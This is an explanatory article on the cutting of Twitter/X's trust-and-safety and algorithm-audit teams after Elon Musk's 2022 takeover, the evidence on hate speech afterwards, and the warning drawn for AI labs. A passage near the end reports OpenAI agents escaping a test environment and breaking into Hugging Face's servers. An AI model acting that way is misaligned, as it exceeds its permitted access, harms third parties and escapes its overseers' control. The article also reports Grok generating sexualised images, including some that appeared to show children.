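# Twitter's safety cuts after Elon Musk's 2022 takeover, and the warning drawn from them for AI labs

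## What did Twitter's safety teams do, and how were they cut?

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, is a social media platform for posting short public messages. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, bought it for $44 billion in late October 2022. Within about a week he had dismissed half of the staff, including nearly everyone in a group that audited the company's own algorithms. Over the following year, the company made further cuts to the teams that wrote and enforced the platform's rules. Commentators have since drawn a warning from this for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's own xAI. They warn that a company's internal safety work lasts only as long as its owner or leader wants it.

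Most of Twitter's safety work fell under trust and safety, the industry's name for the staff and contractors who write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, fraud and illegal content, and build the tools to enforce them. Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams* (2023) counts both a platform's own teams and those at the contracting firms it hires. The largest group was the moderators, who looked at posts and decided whether they broke the rules. Policy staff wrote those rules, and engineers built the systems that looked for spam, influence campaigns and illegal material. Contractors also did some of the technical work. Melissa Ingle, a contract data scientist interviewed in *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022), wrote algorithms to find political misinformation in the United States,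 Brazil, Japan, Argentina and other countries.

The Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, unrelated to the company Meta, studied whether Twitter's own software treated some users worse than others, while moderators checked whether users' posts broke the rules. Twitter formed the team in 2021, in the months after Google fired the co-leader of its ethical AI team, and Gizmodo (2022) noted that it sought out researchers who openly criticised big technology companies. Rumman Chowdhury, the team's engineering director, later wrote about the takeover for The Atlantic in *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside* (2023).

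### What the META team found

The team's best-known work was on how Twitter cropped photos. From 2018 Twitter used a machine-learning model to crop pictures for the timeline. The model, trained on eye-tracking data, scored each region of an image by how likely people were to look there first, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the crop kept a light-skinned face and cut out a dark-skinned one. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias. It had placed faces from two groups in one image, in random order, and recorded which face the model scored higher, repeating this 200 times for each pair of groups. It promised more testing.

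Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) reported the fuller audit in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. If the model had treated two groups equally, it would have favoured each in half the crops. The company published the main results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021): an 8% departure from parity in favour of women over men, 4% in favour of white people over Black people, 7% in favour of white women over Black women, and 2% in favour of white men over Black men. The results did not support another complaint, that the software cropped to women's bodies. For men and women alike, it cropped about three in every 100 images away from the head, to things like the number on a sports jersey.

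Part of the problem was that each crop was based on a single point. A face that scores only slightly higher than its neighbour still takes the whole crop, so a small gap in scores can become a large gap in who appears. Yee and colleagues call this effect argmax bias. They proposed dropping saliency-based cropping altogether rather than balancing the model better, because even perfect parity would have left users with no say in how they appeared. Twitter had started testing uncropped photos in March 2021, and by 19 May it had released them to everyone on its phone apps. Gizmodo credits the META team with the change, though the pressure began with users.

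That summer the team invited outsiders to look for what it had missed. Its "algorithmic bias bounty" was modelled on bug bounties, in which companies reward people who report security flaws. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, a product lead on the team, organised it, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Between 30 July and 6 August anyone could read the cropping code and submit an assessment of its harms. The five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). The winning entry found that the model favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. The team's audit had compared people by race and gender, so it would not have caught a preference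 for slim or young faces.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), the study with the widest political interest, compared how far the same politicians' tweets spread with and without the ranking algorithm. Researchers could make this comparison because Twitter had for years kept a randomly chosen group of accounts on a chronological timeline. The algorithm generally gave politicians more reach. In six of the seven countries studied, it boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left, and in the United States it also favoured right-leaning news outlets. The study did not establish why. Few companies publish such results about their main product, but Twitter released a 27-page paper along with its blog post.

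### The takeover and the first two months

Twitter's researchers had a hard year before Musk owned the company. An article on the Social Science Research Council's site, based on staff interviews and 70 pages of internal documents, describes a research group under Dantley Davis, the vice-president of design. The group's members learned by phone alert during a team outing that Twitter had fired Davis. The turmoil peaked in April 2022, when Musk signed the deal to buy the company.

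The sale closed at the end of October. On his first day as owner, Musk fired the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and other top executives, and removed the board of directors. On 3 November staff received an email saying that layoffs would follow the next day, and many learned they had been laid off when they could no longer log in. About half of the 7,500 employees lost their jobs, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs*. Kristian Lum, a researcher on the META team, wrote that the company had let go "the entire META team minus one". Twitter also eliminated its human rights team and an engineering group that made the site usable for people with disabilities. Amnesty International USA (2022) said it was hard to see how Twitter could still meet its human rights responsibilities.

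Yoel Roth, who ran trust and safety, tweeted that the layoffs that day had affected about 15% of his organisation, compared with roughly 50% of the company, and that front-line moderators were the least affected, Ann Maria Shibu reported for Reuters. Musk said that Twitter's commitment to content moderation was "absolutely unchanged".

Musk tweeted that he had no choice but to cut jobs when the company was losing over $4 million a day, and offered no breakdown of the figure. The purchase had added to Twitter's costs. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) put the debt behind the deal at almost $13 billion, with interest of around $1.5 billion a year, or about $4.1 million a day. That is close to the entire loss Musk cited, though it is unclear whether his figure included the interest. Advertisers were also leaving, which Musk blamed on activists.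 Almost any owner in that position would have cut jobs, but the losses alone don't explain why Twitter cut almost all of the META team while keeping most of its trust and safety staff. Twitter did not immediately answer when Gizmodo asked whether its work on AI accountability would continue.

The lighter treatment lasted about a week. On Saturday 12 November contractors began losing access to their accounts, some before they had been told they had lost their jobs. Sarah Roberts, a scholar of content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the number of contractors cut at more than 3,000. Twitter never confirmed a figure, and Roberts noted that almost all moderators were contractors but that some contractors did other work. Roth had resigned by then, as had several senior people responsible for privacy, security and regulatory compliance.

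In December the company dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a volunteer body of about 100 civil rights, child protection and other groups that had advised it since 2016. The council had no power over decisions, but it had given Twitter regular criticism from outside. On 21 December Musk laid off roughly 30 more people. *More Twitter workers were just laid off, including half the policy team* (Robison, 2022) reports that about half of them came from policy.

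### 2023 and after

On the night of 6 January 2023, Twitter cut at least a dozen trust-and-safety staff in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. According to Wagner's sources, the cuts reached teams working on misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, who had succeeded Roth, disputed part of this, telling Wagner that the company had merged some teams under one leader and dropped roles in areas with too little "volume", but had added staff in appeals. Reuters' *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation* (2023) reports her saying that Twitter had thousands of people working on moderation and had "not made cuts to the teams that do that work daily".

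Recruiting News Network reported that Alphabet also made cuts that winter, shrinking Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, by at least a third.

Irwin resigned at the start of June. *Elon Musk loses two Twitter safety executives in one week* (Counts and Alba, 2023) describes her as one of Musk's most trusted executives, willing to carry out and defend his decisions as he loosened the rules and restored banned accounts. Counts and Alba could not establish why she left. Some outlets linked her exit to a documentary that her team had removed under the hateful-conduct rules and that Musk insisted on keeping up. *Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk's X* (Robison, 2024) treats that link as speculation. In July the new chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, divided the work among three leaders.

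Two more rounds followed in September. In the first week, X laid off between five and ten trust and safety employees, according to an Insider report quoted in Techdirt's *The Only Reason ExTwitter Still Has A Trust And Safety Team*. Later that month, it cut about half of the team that worked against disinformation and election fraud. Marketing Brew's *X lays off half of its election integrity staffers* (2023) notes that the company had announced an expansion of its safety and elections teams about a month earlier. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Axes Half of X's Election Integrity Team* relays a report that X laid off four people in Dublin, including the team's head, leaving at most six people on a team that had around two dozen before the takeover.

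X also tried to rebuild. In early 2024 it announced a centre in Austin, Texas, with 100 in-house moderators. A former employee told Robison that the original plan, from the spring of 2023, was for 500. The former employee also said the company first tested a small group to see whether employees made more accurate decisions than contractors. By February 2024, about a dozen recruits had appeared on LinkedIn.

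In about October 2025, X laid off half of the engineering team that built and ran its systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content, according to The Information. The team had more than 100 people before Musk's takeover and fewer than 20 just before these layoffs. The report dates the layoffs only to "last month", but The Information discussed them on its daily programme of 24 November 2025. Musk's motive had changed since 2022, and he now wanted Grok, the language model made by xAI, which had acquired X that March, to replace as much of X's engineering systems as possible. Some people who knew the work supported the idea. One former insider told Robison in 2024 that AI could judge posts with about 98% accuracy, against 65% for human moderators, but no published test backs those numbers.

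### Who went and who stayed

The best staffing figures come from X, which was legally required to answer questions from Australia's eSafety Commissioner under a transparency notice. The Commissioner published summaries of the answers in January 2024, and an Associated Press story in The Independent said they gave the first specific public figures on where the company had cut. The figures are for the day before Musk took control and a date seven months later.

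| Group | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust-and-safety staff and contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

Trust-and-safety staff fell by 30% overall, but X kept most of the people who judge individual posts and lost most of those who built the tools. Contract moderators' share of this workforce rose from 64% before the sale to 81% seven months later, because nearly everyone else left faster. If the total includes the engineers and both kinds of moderator, the number of people in other trust-and-safety jobs fell from 1,063 in October 2022 to 438 the following May. A source familiar with the work told Robison that the number of moderators matters less than clear policies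 and the systems to apply them, and that X had dismantled both.

Irwin's defence looks half right. Thousands of moderators did remain, and the number on contract fell only slightly. But the number Twitter employed directly fell by more than half over the period, so her statement can be true only of the January round or of the contractors. The number of contract moderators fell by 308 in seven months. Unless Twitter rehired on a large scale, most of the 3,000 or more contractors Roberts estimated were cut in November must have done other work, contrary to a common reading of those cuts.

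Much lower numbers have also circulated. According to the Insider report, trust and safety fell from about 230 people to about 20 by September 2023. That count covers only full-time employees, so it leaves out the contractors who made up most of the Australian count. It must also leave out most of the engineers, since X reported 279 of them before the sale. It ends three months later than the Australian count, after Irwin's departure and the first September layoffs. Some of the 20 were former contractors hired that summer. The Information's figure of more than 100 engineers before the takeover, compared with X's 279, probably also reflects a narrower definition, counting one team that ran particular systems rather than every engineer whose work touched on safety. Roth's 15% covers only a single day.

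## Did the platform become less safe, and were the cuts the cause?

Hate speech on Twitter rose after Musk bought the company, and Twitter took longer to answer people who reported it. It is less clear how far the job cuts were to blame, because the rise began before the layoffs. Within about a month of the sale, Musk had also started restoring banned accounts, put verification up for sale and loosened the rules.

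### Response times

How fast the company answered reports is the measure closest to the work of the people who left. X gave the eSafety Commissioner its median response times before and after the sale. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, they rose 20% for hateful tweets, from 10 hours to 12, and 75% for hateful direct messages, from 16 hours to 28. The delay was longer for direct messages, the channel that depended most on people, since Twitter relied solely on user reports to find hate there.

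Looser rules alone would not have slowed the replies, but a rise in reports would have, and the users Musk reinstated may well have caused one. The figures are also X's own, and eSafety found that several of the company's original answers were incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant.

The share of user reports that X upheld hardly changed. It upheld 0.86% of reports from Australian users before the sale and 0.75% afterwards, a difference that the regulator, eSafety, did not consider significant in its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). Users waited longer for a response after the sale, but the platform had rejected nearly all reports under its previous owners too.

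### Counts of hate speech

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first detailed counts of hateful tweets. The researchers collected words typical of hate communities on Reddit and kept 49 after three people rated how often each word was hateful. They then gathered tweets containing those words from five random five-minute intervals a day throughout 2022 and scored them with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. A tweet counted as hateful if its toxicity score was above 0.7 and its score for sexual content was no higher than 0.3, a limit meant to exclude pornography. Hateful tweets increased sharply after the sale, while tweets containing the ordinary word "thing" stayed level.

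The same researchers followed 195 users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. The hateful share of these users' tweets quadrupled immediately after the sale, then dropped, but still tended to reach levels above October's peak. This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers picked many of these users for tweets posted after the sale, which tends to make the group look worse in that period. The count of all hateful tweets does not have this problem.

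*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) extended the count to 9 June 2023, the end of Musk's time as chief executive. The researchers estimated that hateful posts rose by about 50%, from an average of 2,179 a week before the sale to 3,246 after it, while general posting rose by 8%. The earlier study had found a rise of about 100%. The researchers thought their figure was lower mainly because they had dropped a common insult about intellectual disability from the keywords and because hate speech had already been higher in the weeks just before the sale.

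These are small numbers for a platform of Twitter's size. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages studied, based on 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022 that native speakers labeled. The keyword method finds a tiny fraction of that, mostly the crudest slurs in English. Most of the posts it finds are hateful (91 of 100 that the researchers checked by hand), but it cannot show whether less obvious hate grew at the same rate.

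*Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition* (Miller, Weir and colleagues, 2023), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, gives a broader count for antisemitism. The researchers collected every English-language tweet containing any of 119 words and phrases linked to antisemitism, over a million tweets in all, and combined 22 hate-speech algorithms to classify each one. The weekly average of "plausibly antisemitic" tweets rose from 6,204 between June 2022 and the sale to 12,762 between the sale and 9 February 2023. Miller, the lead researcher, estimates in *Antisemitic speech on Twitter surged 105% after Elon Musk took over* (2023) that the system classified about 75% of tweets correctly.

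The timing of the data collection exaggerates the rise somewhat. The researchers began collecting in early December, so they missed tweets that had already disappeared, and tweets from June had much longer to disappear than tweets from November. The effect is probably too small to explain a doubling. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 20% of hateful tweets had disappeared after five months. If a fifth of the earlier antisemitic tweets were missing, the true weekly average before the sale would be about 7,750, and the increase would still be around 65%.

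*Hate Speech on Elon Musk's Twitter*, a Digital Planet analysis from Tufts University covering March 2022 to early January 2023, also found increases in antisemitic, anti-LGBTQ+ and racial hate.

### Were the cuts the cause?

The layoffs on 4 November cannot have started the rise in hate speech, which was already under way in Hickey and colleagues' weekly figures just before the sale on 27 October. The researchers suggest that users expected Musk to tolerate more because he had said he would. The US midterm elections, held shortly after the sale, may also have contributed.

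Barrie (2022), in *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, examined how Musk's signals affected far-right accounts. From 9 to 11 November 2022, anyone could buy the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts, and two developers published a list of about 138,000 accounts that did. Barrie took 961 of the buyers most central to far-right networks and compared the retweets and likes they received before and after the sale, adjusting for each account's usual level and how much it posted that day. Retweets rose by 70% and likes by 14%, compared with 28% and 4% for 933 other buyers. Relative to that comparison group, retweets of the far-right accounts rose by about a third.

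Barrie attributes the boost to people sympathetic to these accounts joining Twitter or becoming more active. It began with the sale, before the layoffs, and paying for verification brought no visible extra gain. But the data end in late November 2022, too early to rule out a later effect from verification, and Barrie could not separate the effect of new readers from any promotion by Twitter's ranking algorithm.

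Miller and colleagues found 3,855 accounts that were created in the ten days after the sale and went on to post at least one antisemitic tweet. Such accounts were being created at more than triple the earlier rate, but these 3,855 were still under 3% of all the accounts in the study that posted antisemitic tweets. Miller, who has tracked online hate for about ten years, thinks the changes in moderation were "only partly to blame".

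The account amnesty, Musk's decision to reinstate most suspended accounts, came later, on 25 November. That was too late to have started the surge, though it could have prolonged it. By the end of May 2023 X had restored 6,103 accounts, which eSafety takes to be the Australian total, including 194 that Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct. Media reports put the worldwide number above 62,000. X gave the restored accounts no additional scrutiny. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant called the combination of reinstatements and staff cuts "a bit of a perfect storm", and nobody can separate the effects of the two.

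Posts with transphobic slurs rose by about 260%, from 115 a week to 418, while those with racist slurs rose by 42% and those with homophobic slurs by about 30%. Having fewer staff should have increased slurs of every kind by roughly similar proportions. In April 2023 Twitter removed protections for transgender people from its hateful-conduct policy, and in the same month a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman set off a boycott. Politics and the rule change probably explain more of the difference than the drop in moderators does.

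Removals did not clearly fall either. ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) found that about 12% of the antisemitic tweets posted after the sale later became unavailable, compared with 6% of those posted before it. This is weak evidence of stricter enforcement, because users also delete their own tweets and the older tweets had already stayed up for weeks or months when the researchers first collected them. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse in enforcement.

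Twitter's enforcement against hate before the cuts was also weaker than the usual account implies. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their September 2022 tweets five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Twitter was 29 percentage points more likely to remove scams than neutral tweets, and 17 points more likely to remove adult content, but about equally likely to remove hateful and neutral tweets. Musk owned the company for nearly four of those five months, so the results don't isolate enforcement before the sale. They still make one widely reported test less striking. Jones (2023) reported in Fortune that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued, flagged 200 hateful posts to X and found 98% of them still up two weeks later. Without the same test from before the sale, that shows poor enforcement but not a decline.

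Tonneau and colleagues also simulated moderation in which software ranks posts by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people review the highest-ranked posts. With the numbers of moderators that platforms had reported, review prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. On cautious assumptions, the company had too few moderators even before the cuts, and losing 12% of its contract moderators would have made a modest difference. Losing 80% of the safety engineers could matter more, because the reviewers depend on the ranking. In the simulation, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the software's scores, but no program could reliably decide on its own which posts to remove.

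If the loss of engineers did harm, it would probably show up in spam and fake accounts, where Twitter relied most on automated systems. The evidence loosely fits this. Hickey and colleagues' first study used Botometer, which estimates how likely an account is to be automated. Scores for spammers and fake followers rose after the sale, although scores for accounts that fake political support fell among ordinary users. The researchers thought the loss of staff who removed bots was a likely explanation. But they scored every account after the sale, when Twitter had already deleted some of the earlier bots, which may have exaggerated the rise. Real people leaving the platform would also have raised the average.

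Their longer study looked for groups of accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same posts or posted at the same times. It found no significant change in how much these accounts posted. Tweets promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks, which often come from spammers, had been declining before the sale and increased after it. Musk had promised to "defeat the spam bots", but nothing in either study suggests that he had defeated them by mid-2023.

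Of these results, the slower replies are the best evidence that the cuts themselves did harm. The bot findings are considerably weaker evidence of this. The hate-speech counts are better evidence that Musk's public signals changed how people behaved than that the cuts did harm.

### X's defence

Musk called researchers' concerns about hate speech "utterly false" and said views of it were falling. In December 2022 he tweeted a graph of "hate speech impressions" but gave no further supporting data, according to press coverage in a U.S. Congress (2023) hearing record. Views could have fallen even if people posted more hate speech, provided fewer users saw each post. X later said it limited the reach of such posts under a policy of "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach".

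Researchers have no view counts from before the sale, so Hickey and colleagues used likes instead, which tracked views fairly well in 2023. Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, mostly because there were more of these posts. Average likes per post also rose, from 2.4 to 2.7, although a policy of hiding such posts should have reduced the number. Miller and colleagues found that likes per antisemitic tweet fell slightly, from 6.4 to 6.

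X's later enforcement figures give it a better case. ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover* reports that X suspended nearly 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024, compared with 1.6 million in the first half of 2022. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that this "seems to contradict the theory that Musk's X is moderation lite". X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* shows that more than half of the suspensions were for child safety violations, but the remaining 2.5 million still exceed the total for the first half of 2022.

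For hateful conduct, however, X suspended only 2,361 accounts in that half-year. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* lists 2,326 such suspensions in the following six months and 56.6 million user reports of hateful conduct, or about one suspension for every 24,000 reports. X mostly acted on posts instead, removing or labelling 6.1 million for hateful conduct. Of the posts it acted on for hate or abuse, it labelled about 85% and removed only 15%. Software applied nearly four-fifths of the labels, while people made almost all of the removals.

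A platform with more violations will also record more enforcement, so these totals cannot show that X became safer. They also exclude violations that X missed. X acted on 0.0075% of all posts for hateful conduct in late 2024, whereas Tonneau and colleagues judged 0.29% of tweets hateful in September 2022, nearly 40 times the share. The two figures cover different years and use different rules, but those differences probably don't fully explain so large a gap.

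X also relies on Community Notes, which lets users write corrections that appear on misleading posts. It does some of the work that staff once did against misinformation, but it was not built to deal with slurs or abusive direct messages. The platform kept running after the layoffs, and general posting in English rose slightly. This supports Musk's view that Twitter could operate with far fewer people, but it doesn't show that it could do so safely.

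Outside researchers can no longer check much of this. Twitter ended the free data access that most of these studies used, and Hickey and colleagues lost theirs partway through their study. Their count stops in June 2023, long before the scandal over images made by Grok. More recent figures come mainly from X and can be very narrow. For example, X's monthly report for India for September 2025 lists 314 formal complaints about hateful conduct and action on 12 links (X, 2025).

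### Advertisers and revenue

The Star's *Elon Musk's X says it's policing harmful content* (2024) reported that X was trying to reassure advertisers as well as critics when it published its 2024 figures. It had good reason to reassure advertisers. Twitter earned $4.5 billion from advertising in the year before Musk bought it, and his 2022 plan was to reach $12 billion within five years, according to *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was a Fantasy*. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, puts X's 2025 advertising revenue at about $1.8 billion, 60% less than before the sale.

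SpaceX, which now owns X through xAI, disclosed the recent figures in a May 2026 filing before its public share offering. X's advertising revenue grew by $116 million in 2025, and Social Media Today saw some signs of advertisers returning. But advertising revenue appears to have been about $100 million lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because X was overhauling its advertising system.

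Lost advertising is a poor measure of safety, because companies began pulling out within days of the sale, before they could have seen much effect from the cuts. The takeover did cost the company revenue, but Musk still did not restore the teams, and X cut its anti-spam engineers again in 2025 even though advertising was growing.

Advertisers also have less leverage over X's owner than they did in 2022. SpaceX, which now owns X, took in $11.4 billion from satellite internet in 2025, about 61% of its revenue, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026). Its total revenue was therefore nearly $19 billion, and it would lose about a tenth of that if every advertiser left X.

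## Who uses Twitter as a warning about AI labs, and do events at the labs bear it out?

Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's META team until Musk dismissed it. In her February 2023 Atlantic essay, she argued that the takeover showed why tech companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. She extended the argument to AI labs that December in an opinion piece for The Information, a month after OpenAI's board fired and then rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Chowdhury thought OpenAI looked even more like an ordinary for-profit company after the crisis. Companies serve the public good when it aligns with profit, she wrote. Twitter's staff had seen this when the board, which owed a legal duty to shareholders, sold the company to the highest bidder.

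Casey Newton made a similar comparison in June 2024, after 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Newton described a pattern already seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritises their work for a while. Then executives lose interest, commercial pressure takes over and the team's funding shrinks. When some members speak out, the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

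Neither writer fully explains why a company's safety teams can disappear within days, but the argument can be pieced together from what they and others have said. Newton's point is that safety staff keep their jobs only as long as the company's leaders want them. Their work also costs money or slows products down. Jevin West, an information scientist at the University of Washington, said of companies racing to build AI that "they probably don't want teams slowing them down". A company's safety promises are voluntary, so they do not bind whoever runs it next, as Chowdhury's account of the sale implies.

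Chowdhury and Newton describe different dangers, however. Chowdhury's example is a new owner who can end a team's work overnight, while Newton's is a team that declines slowly under the same executives. A lab could be well protected against a hostile buyer and still lose its safety staff in the way Newton describes.

### The 2023 reports

Press reports in the spring of 2023 mostly treated Twitter as one case among several. *'It's an especially bad time'* (Duffy, 2023), the CNN article that quoted West, listed Twitter's cuts alongside those at Microsoft and at Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming platform, and noted that Meta planned to cut non-technical staff. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, which researches online safety, told Duffy that Twitter's move "provided cover" for the other companies. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) described a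 similar Financial Times list that also included Google. Google called the claims inaccurate and said it was still investing in responsible AI.

Tech companies had begun cutting ethics teams before Musk bought Twitter. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, in September 2022, the month before the sale. It told Bove that most of them had moved to product teams. Microsoft made its deepest cut to an AI ethics team in October, probably also before the sale. Musk's example may still have made later cuts easier to defend. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, suggested another reason for the cuts. Companies had spent years building up these teams and critics kept attacking them anyway, so chief executives may have begun to ask whether the investment was worth it.

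Bove also pointed out that Musk had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Musk had dismissed the META team less than five months earlier. This suggests that a leader's public worry about AI is a poor guide to whether he will keep the people who study its harms.

Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok and was a director of trust and safety at the games company Rockstar, draws different lessons for AI. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) lists five: put social scientists and other specialists on safety teams, design for safety from the start, publish test results including failures, prepare for unexpected harms, and involve the people most likely to be hurt. She doesn't mention Twitter's cuts. Her advice is mostly about how to do safety work well, and much of it assumes the company wants to keep doing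 it.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's case is the clearest evidence of why a company's leaders cut such a team, because someone recorded the meeting where an executive explained the decision. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. At its peak in 2020 it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in the company, leaving about seven on the team. In the recorded meeting, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said the team was "evolving" and would not go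 away. On 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

This fits the claim that companies cut safety teams because they slow products down, but not the claim that the whole safety function can vanish. Microsoft kept three other groups working on AI risks, including the Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules. The company told Duffy that it had "hundreds of people" on such work. Former members of the team replied that product staff often could not see how the office's principles applied to them, and that their team had shown them how. Microsoft lost the team that did this work, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it the product teams took over.

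Keeping a team does not guarantee that anyone will act on its advice, either. In 2022 Microsoft's ethics and society team warned that Bing Image Creator could closely copy the style of living artists. It suggested blocking their names from prompts, or setting up a marketplace to sell the work of artists whose names users searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had made other changes before the launch to address the team's concerns.

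### OpenAI

OpenAI has broken up three teams that did safety-related work since 2024, all while Altman was chief executive. The best known, Superalignment, was meant to find ways to control AI systems once they became smarter than people. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it almost immediately. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

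In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, law professor Salib (2024) took the resignations as proof that the company had abandoned its concern about catastrophic risk. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on that risk, so people who cared about it would leave only if the company had given up on it. That reasoning looks weaker now, because Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar research and Sutskever founded his own lab. Leike's complaint about computing power is stronger evidence. If he was right, OpenAI broke its promise within a year, under the same leader who had made it. Such promises would then be even more fragile than Chowdhury's worry about a new owner implies.

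The breakup of the other two teams is weaker evidence. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left in October 2024, and the company then split up his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other groups. In February 2026 CNN cited a Platformer report that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's goal of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN. Because of that team's promotional role, its loss is weaker evidence about safety testing than the loss of Superalignment.

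CNN, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

A larger dispute began on 1 October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak had been METR's technical contact and Balesni had also worked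 on OpenAI's own investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not. In a letter, the three denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Balesni wrote that they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

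OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published details of the violations, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Three dismissals also do not end OpenAI's safety work. But if the researchers' account is accurate, the company singled people out for their contact with an outside evaluator, which is worrying in a way that Twitter's mass layoffs were not. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, keeping the reasons secret may make other staff more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

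### xAI

xAI offers the most direct comparison, because Musk runs it as well. But xAI never had a large safety staff to dismiss. For most of 2025 its AI safety team, which dealt with major harms such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, consisted of two or three people, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

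In early December 2025 three senior xAI employees announced that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team working on the safety of Grok's training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Around the same time, Musk held a meeting at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator, according to a source quoted in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*.

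That month xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, and by late December users were posting public requests for the chatbot to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

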